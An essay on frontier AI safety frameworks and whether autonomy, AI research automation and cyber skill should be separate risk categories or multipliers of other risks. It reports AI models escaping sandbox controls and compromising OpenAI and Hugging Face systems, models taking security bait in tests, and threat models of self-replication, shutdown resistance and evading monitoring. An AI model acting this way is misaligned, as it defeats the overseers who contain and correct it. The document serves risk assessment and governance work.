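# Autonomy, AI research automation and cyber skill in AI risk frameworks: separate risk categories or multipliers of other risks

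## How safety frameworks sort risks, and three capabilities that are hard to sort

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will decide which safeguards they need. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

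The frameworks deal with a short list of extreme outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Developers sort these risks into categories, and each category usually gets its own tests, thresholds and safeguards. This works fairly well for biological weapons but badly for three abilities: acting for long stretches without human direction, doing AI research, and breaking into computer systems. Each can lead to disaster directly and can also make disasters in the other categories more likely, larger or harder to stop. Developers have not settled whether such an ability needs its own category, belongs inside the assessment of every other category, or both.

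### From threat model to decision

Biological weapons are the simplest example of how a framework works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that AI could lower the barriers to creating known or even novel biological threats. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework describes what a developer does about that risk, although Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting that version in August 2026.

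OpenAI starts from a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead, through an actor and a series of steps, to a specific harm. In its biology threat model, a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background, uses the model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI uses the threat model to set in advance a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. A model crosses the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

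OpenAI then tests what the model knows about five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It also tests whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to elicit it.

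If the model crosses the threshold, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before release. Security controls make the model harder to steal, while refusals, monitoring and access limits guard against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the test results and the evidence for the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent or could carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human involved. At that level, OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

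To show that safeguards are good enough, developers are moving towards the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe in a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's first policy tied levels of capability to fixed packages of safeguards. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a given catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. This change matters for the three capabilities that are hard to sort, because such an argument has to address anything that could make the catastrophe more likely, whatever its category, while a checklist for biology can leave out everything else.

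The Frontier Model Forum argued in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without thresholds set in advance, safety decisions may become more ad hoc and it becomes harder to hold anyone accountable for them. The Forum compared several ways of setting thresholds. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. An explicit limit on risk, such as a given number of expected deaths at a given probability, comes closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. A developer can also start from an intolerable outcome and test whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, though the Forum concedes that these can miss how people will use a system after release.

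### How developers choose their categories

A risk is suited to a framework, on the account in Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), if it has four features:

- The model adds something to what people could already do with existing tools.
- The potential harm is severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one.
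- The harm could arrive at once or be impossible to reverse, so that there may be no time to react.

OpenAI's criteria are similar, but they also require that the company be able to build tests that closely track the potential for harm.

Criteria like these suit weapons better than they suit general abilities. A path from a working pathogen to mass death is easy to describe. The ability to work unattended for a week would usually lead to a particular disaster only in combination with some other ability, and it isn't obvious which disaster the tests should track. In 2025, for example, OpenAI put autonomy on a secondary list of "Research Categories", on the grounds that the threat models were not yet mature. The same list includes abilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks.

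The Frontier Model Forum found its members converging on three risk domains. Two are familiar: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and advanced cyberattacks. The third is "advanced autonomous behavior", which covers AI systems that act against human intentions and AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. The Forum calls these risks entirely novel, with no established way to assess them. It lists them partly because self-improvement could shorten the time available to deal with other risks. That reason treats self-improvement as a multiplier of other risks, even though the Forum places it in a separate domain.

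The oddity comes from mixing two kinds of category. A harm domain is a category that developers define by the damage, such as biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. An enabling capability is something the model can do that makes harm in several domains likelier, larger or harder to stop, whether or not it also causes harm directly. (The Forum's own phrase "enabling capability threshold" is much broader and covers any ability that could lead to extreme harm, such as doctoral-level skill in biology.)

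Most frameworks contain both kinds. In METR's comparison, eight of the twelve list AI research, autonomy or loss of control alongside weapons or misuse. Google DeepMind lists machine learning research and misalignment alongside CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, lists only biological threats and cyberattacks, and Meta lists only those two and chemical weapons.

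The mixing probably comes from how analysts build threat models rather than from carelessness. They can start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might help cause it, or start with an ability and ask where it might lead. The Frontier Model Forum says that effective threat modelling typically combines both, and combining them produces both kinds of category. As a result, the same ability can be classified differently in different frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives AI self-improvement its own category and keeps long-range autonomy on the secondary list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, puts both under "loss of control".

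### The three capabilities

Agentic autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without human direction. OpenAI's version, "long-range autonomy", has a high threshold because the model must be able to take enough steps on its own to carry out a severe threat, such as a cyberattack. Autonomy would cause harm directly if a model copied itself, acquired money and computing power, resisted shutdown and committed crimes that added up to a catastrophe. It could also enable harm by people, as in the biological example. A novice with a knowledgeable chatbot still has to do the work, but if the model can run the whole process through laboratory equipment, the novice's lack of skill is no longer a safeguard.

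AI research automation is the use of AI to do the work of AI researchers. The enabled harm is that a model with too little knowledge of biology to be dangerous might help build a successor with enough, before safeguards are ready. Anthropic writes that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop "very quickly". The direct harm, which is more debatable, is that development outpaces oversight and people lose control of the AI system itself. Research injures nobody by itself, and the loss of control would come through whatever system the research produced, so a sceptic could fairly call this another enabled harm. Anthropic also worries about a sudden shift in the global balance of power, which is perhaps a better candidate for a harm that belongs to research automation alone.

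Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to carry out attacks. It can cause harm directly and also enable other harms, although it looks like the easiest of the three to sort because attacks on computer systems are already a harm domain. A model that shuts down a power grid does direct harm in that domain. But developers also rely on computer systems to contain their models. They test a model inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch it with monitoring software. A model that could get past both, given enough autonomy, could compromise what OpenAI describes as its ability "to track and mitigate all other risks", and so enable almost any kind of harm.

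The three capabilities overlap. A model that can do a researcher's job must be able to work alone for a long time, so Microsoft puts AI research inside its autonomy category. Cyber skill is often of little use unless the model can also keep working until an attack is complete.

### Misuse and misalignment

Frameworks treat misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, differently from misalignment, in which the model itself does harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user.

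The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. Refusing dangerous requests and vetting customers are ways to stop a malicious user, but a misaligned model doesn't need anyone to make a dangerous request. OpenAI lists other claims that a developer might try to establish to address misalignment: that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, that oversight would catch a misaligned model, that the system's design leaves it no way to act, or that it lacks the autonomous ability to do the damage. The last claim has been the easy one to make, but it fails in both biology and cyber as models become more autonomous.

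In 2026, OpenAI had its own case of misalignment during internal tests of its models' hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The testers had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full ability, but nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models' cyber skill and autonomy caused this harm directly, without a malicious user.

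A few weeks after pausing some training over the incident, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes protections against harmful cyber actions, whether they come from misuse or misalignment. To check for misuse, the company tried to trick the model into helping with attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To check for misalignment, the company gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security infrastructure as bait. Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence of good results on the other, so a single threshold for cyber skill has to trigger two separate lines of work.

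Biological risk, by contrast, depends mainly on human misuse, at least for now. The novice in OpenAI's threat model is a malicious user, and a model that only answers questions about pathogens is dangerous mainly when someone uses the answers to cause harm. Autonomy could make biological risk less dependent on such a person too.

### What the dispute is about

Suppose a developer's new model can work unattended for two days, while the previous one could manage only two hours. The new model is no better at answering questions about pathogens. Has the risk of biological weapons gone up?

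One approach is to give autonomy its own threshold. A team measures how long and how well the model works alone, and if the model passes the threshold, certain safeguards apply regardless of the biology test results. The multiplier approach sets no separate threshold for autonomy. Instead, the biology and cyber teams rerun their tests with the model acting as an agent, and the developer adds safeguards only if the risk in one of those domains has risen enough. METR reports that Meta handles automated AI research in roughly this way, as an "enabling capability" that Meta has to account for in its other evaluations. A developer can also use both approaches, but this means more testing and some double counting.

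The positions are closer than they first look, because a developer can give a capability its own category on the grounds that it multiplies other risks. Anthropic lists automated research separately partly for this reason. People who agree about how the harm would happen can still disagree about where to put the capability in the framework.

How a framework classifies a capability still affects which tests a developer runs. If autonomy counts only as a multiplier, there may be no test for a model that copies itself and steals money without involving weapons. If it is only a separate category, the biology team may keep testing a chatbot when the product is an agent. Moving a capability to another category can also add or remove whole classes of safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI requires protections against misuse for biology, protections against both misuse and misalignment for cyber skill,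 and only security controls for AI self-improvement.

This choice also affects who is responsible for managing the risk. A separate category can have a risk owner, a person or team responsible for assessing the risk and for making sure its safeguards are adequate. A multiplier affects the work of every risk owner, and someone still has to decide whether the biology lead, the cyber lead or a third person is responsible for noticing that a new model can work alone for two days.

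## The case for separate categories with their own thresholds

People who favour separate categories argue that autonomy, AI research automation and cyber skill can each lead to severe harm by its own path. They also argue that a threshold creates a duty to act, while treating a capability as a factor in other risks does not. If autonomy has its own threshold, for example, someone has to measure how long a new model can work alone, and the company has already decided what it will do if the model can work alone for two days. Supporters add that the three capabilities need different tests and experts, and that a separate category may catch harms nobody has modelled yet. OpenAI has separate categories for cyber skill and AI research, but in 2025 it declined to create one for autonomy, which some of its critics think was a mistake.

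### How each capability could cause severe harm

Cyber skill is the clearest case for a separate category. OpenAI places a model at its High level if the model can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The harm at that level is mostly an increase in the kinds of attacks that already happen, because attackers would need fewer skilled people. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) in many well-protected critical systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI fears that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, without using a pathogen or any other weapon.

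By September 2026 a model with these abilities existed. OpenAI reported that Astra had turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack. When the browser opened an HTML file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control. These were controlled tests, and an attack on a power grid would also require other things, such as a way into the grid's network. But the path to such an attack is credible, which is enough for a threat model even if no such disaster has happened.

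Autonomy is harder to classify because OpenAI split it into two capabilities. The company defines long-range autonomy so that the severe harm always belongs to another category, such as cyberattacks, which makes it purely an enabling capability. Autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that survives on its own, copies itself and acquires resources. OpenAI includes severe harm in the definition of this second capability, so it has a direct path to harm by definition, but how likely that path is remains an open question.

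AI research automation could lead to harm if research outpaces oversight and the developer loses control, though whether that counts as a direct harm is disputable.

### What a threshold obliges a developer to do

If a biology team lists a new model's skill as an agent among the factors that raise the risk, it may give that factor a lot of weight or hardly any, and nobody outside can tell which. A threshold removes some of that freedom, because the company writes down the consequence before knowing which model will reach it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had created its framework as a guide for identifying progress and then "planning what our company would do as those capabilities emerge".

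OpenAI's Astra model was a test of this. That August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new security requirements.

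This is weaker evidence for thresholds than it looks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the possible Critical finding and the Hugging Face incident. The two-week training pause followed the incident, and a company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems would probably have stopped some training even without a threshold. The delay to Astra's release is easier to attribute to the framework, which requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level. Everyone also agrees that attacks on computer systems are a harm domain, so the episode doesn't settle whether autonomy or research automation would benefit from the same treatment.

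Thresholds also affect disclosure. OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations for each of its Tracked Categories, the ones with binding thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that this promise does not mention the Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy. For those, OpenAI aims only to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The company could find a large jump in autonomy and have no firm duty to publish the measurement.

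The duty has gaps even for Tracked Categories. According to the same critique, OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it has to announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. A threshold with those exceptions still binds a company more than an unweighted factor does, though perhaps by less than its supporters would like.

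### Different tests and different experts

One reason OpenAI gave for separating self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy is that they are tested differently. A virologist can judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen, but has no special ability to judge whether the model can do a research engineer's job. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November release, has separate sets of evaluations for biology, cyber skill and self-improvement. If research automation were only a factor in the biology and cyber assessments, the teams doing those assessments would have little reason to run the self-improvement tests.

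A separate category gives a developer a reason to bring in outside specialists, but the developer still has to do it. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, the GPT-5.5 system card lists external evaluators for two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation covered biology. The same US centre, its British counterpart and the security company Irregular covered cyber skill. Only OpenAI itself evaluated self-improvement, the category with the highest commercial stakes.

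### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe.
- Net new: nobody could produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
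- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI published its verdicts but no score for each capability on each criterion. Its definitions and threat models suggest roughly the following.

| Criterion | Offensive cyber capability | AI research automation | Long-range autonomy | Autonomous replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
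| Plausible | Yes, through attacks on military or industrial systems | Yes, if new risks outpace oversight | Only alongside another dangerous capability | Arguable; OpenAI called the threat model immature |
| Measurable | Yes, by asking for working exploits | Partly; research tasks are easier to test than overall acceleration | Not well enough in 2025, according to OpenAI | Early tests existed in 2025 |
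| Severe | Yes | Yes, if people lose control | Depends on the other capability | Yes, by definition |
| Net new | Yes, in scale and cost | Yes | Probably, since the attacker needs no human operator | Yes; older worms spread but could not adapt or earn money |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Often instantaneous | Potentially irremediable | Depends on the other capability | Potentially irremediable if copies survive |

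Cyber skill meets the criteria fairly easily. The only one it might seem to fail is novelty, because criminals and governments already attack computer systems, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if frontier AI makes it possible on a larger scale, more cheaply or for people who could not have managed it before.

OpenAI argues that self-improvement should be its own category because a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" is a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Self-improvement doesn't obviously meet the measurability criterion, which calls for tests that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI has evaluations for research ability, but it also describes the acceleration as hard to track and its consequences as hard to predict.

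Long-range autonomy does not qualify as a Tracked Category partly because of how it is defined, since the severity and permanence of the harm depend on what else the model can do. Replication is harder to exclude. OpenAI's stated reason for excluding both is that their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive, although they deserved more research and could qualify later. For replication, OpenAI lists conversion into a Tracked Category as a future response. For long-range autonomy, it lists an extra report on misalignment safeguards when the model is also dangerous in a category that OpenAI already tracks. OpenAI therefore seems to regard replication as a future category and long-range autonomy as something to consider alongside the existing ones.

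Self-improvement and replication seem more alike than their placement on OpenAI's two separate lists implies. In both cases the harm is speculative, the path to it is long, and the tests measure parts of the ability rather than the disaster itself. OpenAI may have treated them differently because it had better tests for research work. It may also have wanted to set an early threshold for the capability it was most actively trying to build.

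### The self-improvement thresholds, step by step

OpenAI measures self-improvement against its own researchers as they worked in 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The threshold concerns the total help researchers get, so a model might reach it without being able to do an assistant's whole job. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents in detail, found this a little odd in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He guessed that one strong assistant each would speed up the work by something like 50 to 100%, and wondered why OpenAI hadn't just named a percentage. He also questioned the 2024 baseline, and thought the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High against a 2021 baseline.

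OpenAI first uses automated evaluations, with indicative scores set in advance, to test whether a model has reached the threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. It also considers how sound the tests were, so a score alone doesn't determine the decision.

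If a model is at High, the 2025 framework requires security controls against theft and nothing else specific to self-improvement. OpenAI treats this level mainly as an early warning, and by then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator, meant to give warning before progress accelerates, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that the model has caused a generational improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace has held for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Reaching Critical triggers the same halt on further development as in biology.

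If "several months" means three, a developer could go through about three generations of models before the lagging indicator confirms a problem. Mowshowitz thought four or more was likelier, because each new model would help to build the next. If it means six, work at five times the 2024 pace would produce 30 months of progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* puts this at roughly three years and notes that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up as its threshold. It also objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a superhuman research scientist. It proposes instead halting once models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a good human researcher two months, with an independent body deciding whether models have reached that level.

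OpenAI has a partial answer. Mowshowitz reports being told that the lagging indicator is only a backstop. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. But the leading indicator has no benchmark, so a great deal depends on the forecast. The GPT-6.2 card has separate sections on tests for High and Critical biological capability, while its section on self-improvement tests covers only High.

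OpenAI has now released a model that meets the High threshold. When it launched o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under the 2025 framework, neither reached High in any Tracked Category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, still placed all three models below High for self-improvement. By September the company had what it called an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and released it, making it the first such model available outside the company. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold.

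OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks for that release, which is more than the 2025 rules specify for self-improvement at High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave the company credit for admitting the result "rather than dodging", but did not expect the measures to be enough in the situations where they would matter most.

This finding supports a separate category, because a biology or cyber test would not have produced it, but the duty attached to it was light. In response to the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had tentatively suggested that internal use of a model at this level should trigger safeguards against misalignment. That seems right, because the research that might escape control takes place inside the company, and preventing outsiders from stealing the model does little to limit what the model does for its own developer.

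### Harms that nobody has modelled

Mowshowitz's main objection to the 2025 framework is that it covers only dangers OpenAI can name and measure. He strongly disliked the demotion of long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, and thought it clearly untrue that these threats were too immature to track. Autonomy was improving quickly, and results on a new benchmark, RepliBench, suggested to him that models could nearly replicate on their own. He called it "doomed" to defend only against moves that one can lay out in detail. He argued that developers should not expect to list in advance the options of a system that knows more than their staff.

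Treating autonomy as a multiplier accounts only for its effect on risks the developer has already identified. If the biology and cyber teams each find that greater autonomy adds little to their existing threat models, the developer will conclude that little has changed. A separate threshold for autonomy could help because it applies as soon as the model has the ability, even if nobody has worked out which disaster it could lead to.

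Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for the demoted capabilities even if it could not yet measure them well. Staff would make a qualitative judgement, and a model they suspected of being High would count as High. For replication, he proposed reusing a line from OpenAI's previous framework, under which a model that can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction is Critical. A model that needs explicit instructions to do the same would be High.

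One practical argument for OpenAI's caution is that without a threat model, testers don't know what to test and the Safety Advisory Group cannot tell when safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's critics disagree about whether the previous framework's category for "unknown unknowns" was useful. Mowshowitz regretted its removal, while *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supported the removal, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. The argument from unmodelled harms is therefore more convincing for a specific ability, such as replication, than for a category covering everything nobody has thought of.

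The claim that replication is immature has also become harder to defend. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a prototype worm built by academics in Canada and Britain with colleagues at the software company ServiceNow. The worm uses language models that anyone can download to devise an attack tailored to each computer it encounters. It then runs those models on the graphics chips of the computers it has captured, so it needs no computing power of its own. It can survive, spread and acquire resources, which covers much of OpenAI's definition. But researchers designed it to spread, and the prototype is far from causing thousands of deaths.

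The worm also spreads by hacking, which makes it hard to classify. As written, OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers only harm that does not draw on capabilities in the Tracked Categories, so the worm would be a cyber risk. Mowshowitz first read the passage that way, but was assured that OpenAI did not mean it. On the literal reading, the replication category would cover only models that spread without hacking, for example by renting servers with money they had earned. Much of what people fear about replication would then already fall under the cyber threshold.

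### Does faster research harm anyone directly?

Someone could accept all of this for cyber skill and still object that faster AI research doesn't itself kill anyone. It only leads sooner to a model that knows more biology or is better at hacking, and the developer already tests each new frontier model for both. Good tests will detect a dangerous model whether it took two years to build or two months. On this view, a self-improvement category counts the same deaths twice.

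But tests take time too, and research can get ahead of them. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four weeks, as in OpenAI's Critical scenario, while a laboratory study of how much one model helps with biology takes three months. By the time the results come in, the company has built about three more generations, so even an excellent test describes a model that has already been replaced. Safeguards have the same problem if building and attack-testing them takes longer than producing the next model.

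So acceleration undermines the developer's procedure for assessing every risk, including biology and cyber skill, which makes it more than another factor for the biology team to consider. A biology lead who finds that models are arriving too quickly can ask for more staff or block a release, but would normally have no authority to slow down research across the company. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a halt on development, gives somebody that authority in principle.

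The case for a separate threshold for research automation needs only the claim that testing each model domain by domain can fail when models arrive too fast, and that claim is hard to deny. The case doesn't depend on proving that research automation harms people directly, since some system still has to act, or help someone to act, before anyone gets hurt.

A better sceptical response is that automated research would also speed up safety work. OpenAI is counting on this. It says in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment and find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. Its target date for the automated researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security. If such a system could design tests and safeguards as quickly as it designed new models, oversight might keep up.

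Some of the work would probably get faster, especially writing evaluations and searching for weaknesses in safeguards. But laboratory studies, construction of secure facilities, and decisions by boards and governments would not become five times faster just because programming did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to share the worry that oversight may not keep up. His essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination and devotes a section to pacing recursive self-improvement. There would be little need to discuss pacing if oversight could be relied on to speed up by itself.

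## The case for treating the three capabilities as multipliers

The worry that AI research could outpace oversight is already partly a multiplier argument, because faster research would do its damage by making other harms more likely. People who favour the multiplier view apply the same reasoning to autonomy and cyber skill. They want developers to start from each possible harm, estimate its likelihood and size, and count each capability wherever it changes the estimate. Google DeepMind's term for this idea is "cross-cutting risk factor". Cyberattacks would remain a harm domain under this view, but cyber skill would also count towards biological risk and any other risk it increased.

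One argument for this approach is that no capability causes harm alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, calls capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. Harm also requires someone to use the capability (or a model that acts unprompted) and a vulnerable target. General risk management already uses the term "risk source" for this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard definition covers anything that could give rise to risk "alone or in combination".

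Taken literally, this argument is too broad, because knowledge of pathogens is also only an input. Autonomy differs in that the ability to work alone for two days matters for nearly every kind of disaster, while knowledge of pathogens matters mostly for one. A developer that assesses autonomy only as a separate category may therefore miss most of its effect.

### Expected harm as a product

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying three things. For one route to harm in one domain:

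expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same formula for misuse. They apply it to each route with and without AI, then add up the differences to get the harm AI adds.

Most attempts involve several steps, and all of them have to work. The probability of success is then also a product:

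probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, the chance of completing it is one minus the chance that both fail. For example, two methods that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance of completing the step.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a route has four steps and each succeeds half the time. An attempt then succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% of the time. If a new model raises two of the steps to 0.9, an attempt succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20.25% of the time. That is more than three times as often, although no single step has become twice as likely to succeed. If the model also lets attackers try twice as often, expected harm rises to about 6.5 times its old level.

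The example assumes that improving two steps leaves the other two, and the severity, unchanged. Jackson and colleagues say that risk modellers often assume this kind of independence but that it is rarely justified, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If the probability of success at each of the four steps rose to 0.9, an attempt would succeed about 66% of the time. Defenders might also respond, which would lower that figure.

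A multiplier adds little to the chance of success when that chance is very low. If one of the two unimproved steps succeeds only 1% of the time, the new model multiplies overall success by the same factor as before, but raises it only from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

The formula also lets us compare a capability's direct harm with the harm it enables. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that autonomy directly causes 1 unit of expected harm a year, through models that copy themselves and steal money. Three other domains have expected harms of 1, 2 and 4 units, and autonomy raises each of them by half. That adds 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5 units, so a developer that looked only at the direct harm would miss 3.5 of the 4.5 units. The sum assumes that no event counts in two domains and that a rise in one domain doesn't affect the others.

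The conclusion depends on how much autonomy raises harm in the other domains. If the rise were less than about 14%, the direct harm would be larger than the indirect harm. Even when the indirect harm is larger, the direct harm still exists, so a sensible version of the multiplier view needs somewhere to count it, perhaps in a domain for loss of control.

### Four ways to enable harm

The three capabilities can enable harm in at least four ways, which affect different parts of the formula and fail for different reasons.

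The most familiar mechanism is replacing skilled human labour, which requires agentic autonomy, some competence at the task and access to suitable tools. This increases both the number of attempts and the chance of success at any step that used to need an expert. Murray and Barrett's group split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could both lead more people to try and let each of them work faster. A plot that needs fewer people also has fewer members who might back out or go to the police.

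But an attacker may lack materials or money rather than labour, and a model that can work for long periods would then help little. Long tasks also give a model many chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time will finish the whole task only about 36% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

A model with cyber skill can enable harm by breaking into protected systems to get something an attacker lacks, such as unpublished research, a password, computing power or control of a machine. The effect can be very large when a step would otherwise be unlikely to succeed. Raising that step's chance of success from 1% to 50% makes the whole route 50 times as likely to succeed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge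 and privileged access to a computer system. Together these could allow sophisticated attack planning that would be impossible if any one of them were missing.

The break-in is also an extra step, which can fail or alert the victim. It is useless if the important system isn't connected to a network, or if the attacker can't understand what the model has stolen.

A model with enough cyber skill and autonomy can also weaken the safeguards that other categories rely on, which makes harm more likely in several domains at once. Biological risk then rises above the developer's earlier estimate, which assumed that the safeguards worked, even if the model has learned no biology.

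The size of this effect depends on how good the safeguards were. Removing a filter that stopped 10% of otherwise successful attempts raises successes by about 11%, while removing one that stopped 99% multiplies them by 100. So a developer that relies on excellent safeguards to release a very dangerous model has the most to lose from a model that can disable them. The effect is smaller if some protections, such as a DNA supplier's checks on its customers' orders, don't depend on the developer's computers.

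The fourth way, in which AI research automation speeds the arrival of other capabilities, fits the formula worst, because a formula for harm in a single year has no term for dates. To include them, a developer has to add up harm over time. Suppose a dangerous capability causes 2 units of harm a year until adequate safeguards exist. If research automation brings the capability forward by 18 months, total harm rises by 3 units if the safeguards arrive on their original date, but doesn't change if they also arrive 18 months earlier.

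The gap between the two dates is therefore what matters, and faster research could widen or narrow it. The effect may also be small if AI companies are short of chips or experimental results rather than researchers. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models are snapshots, which describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. Although such models can represent a more skilled attacker, they can't represent a shrinking amount of time to prepare.

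### Routes that cross domains

A risk that looks acceptable when testers examine one capability may become unacceptable when they add another. Murray and Barrett's group give this as one of the main reasons to build risk models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action in a suitable workflow, so assessors should examine how these abilities interact.

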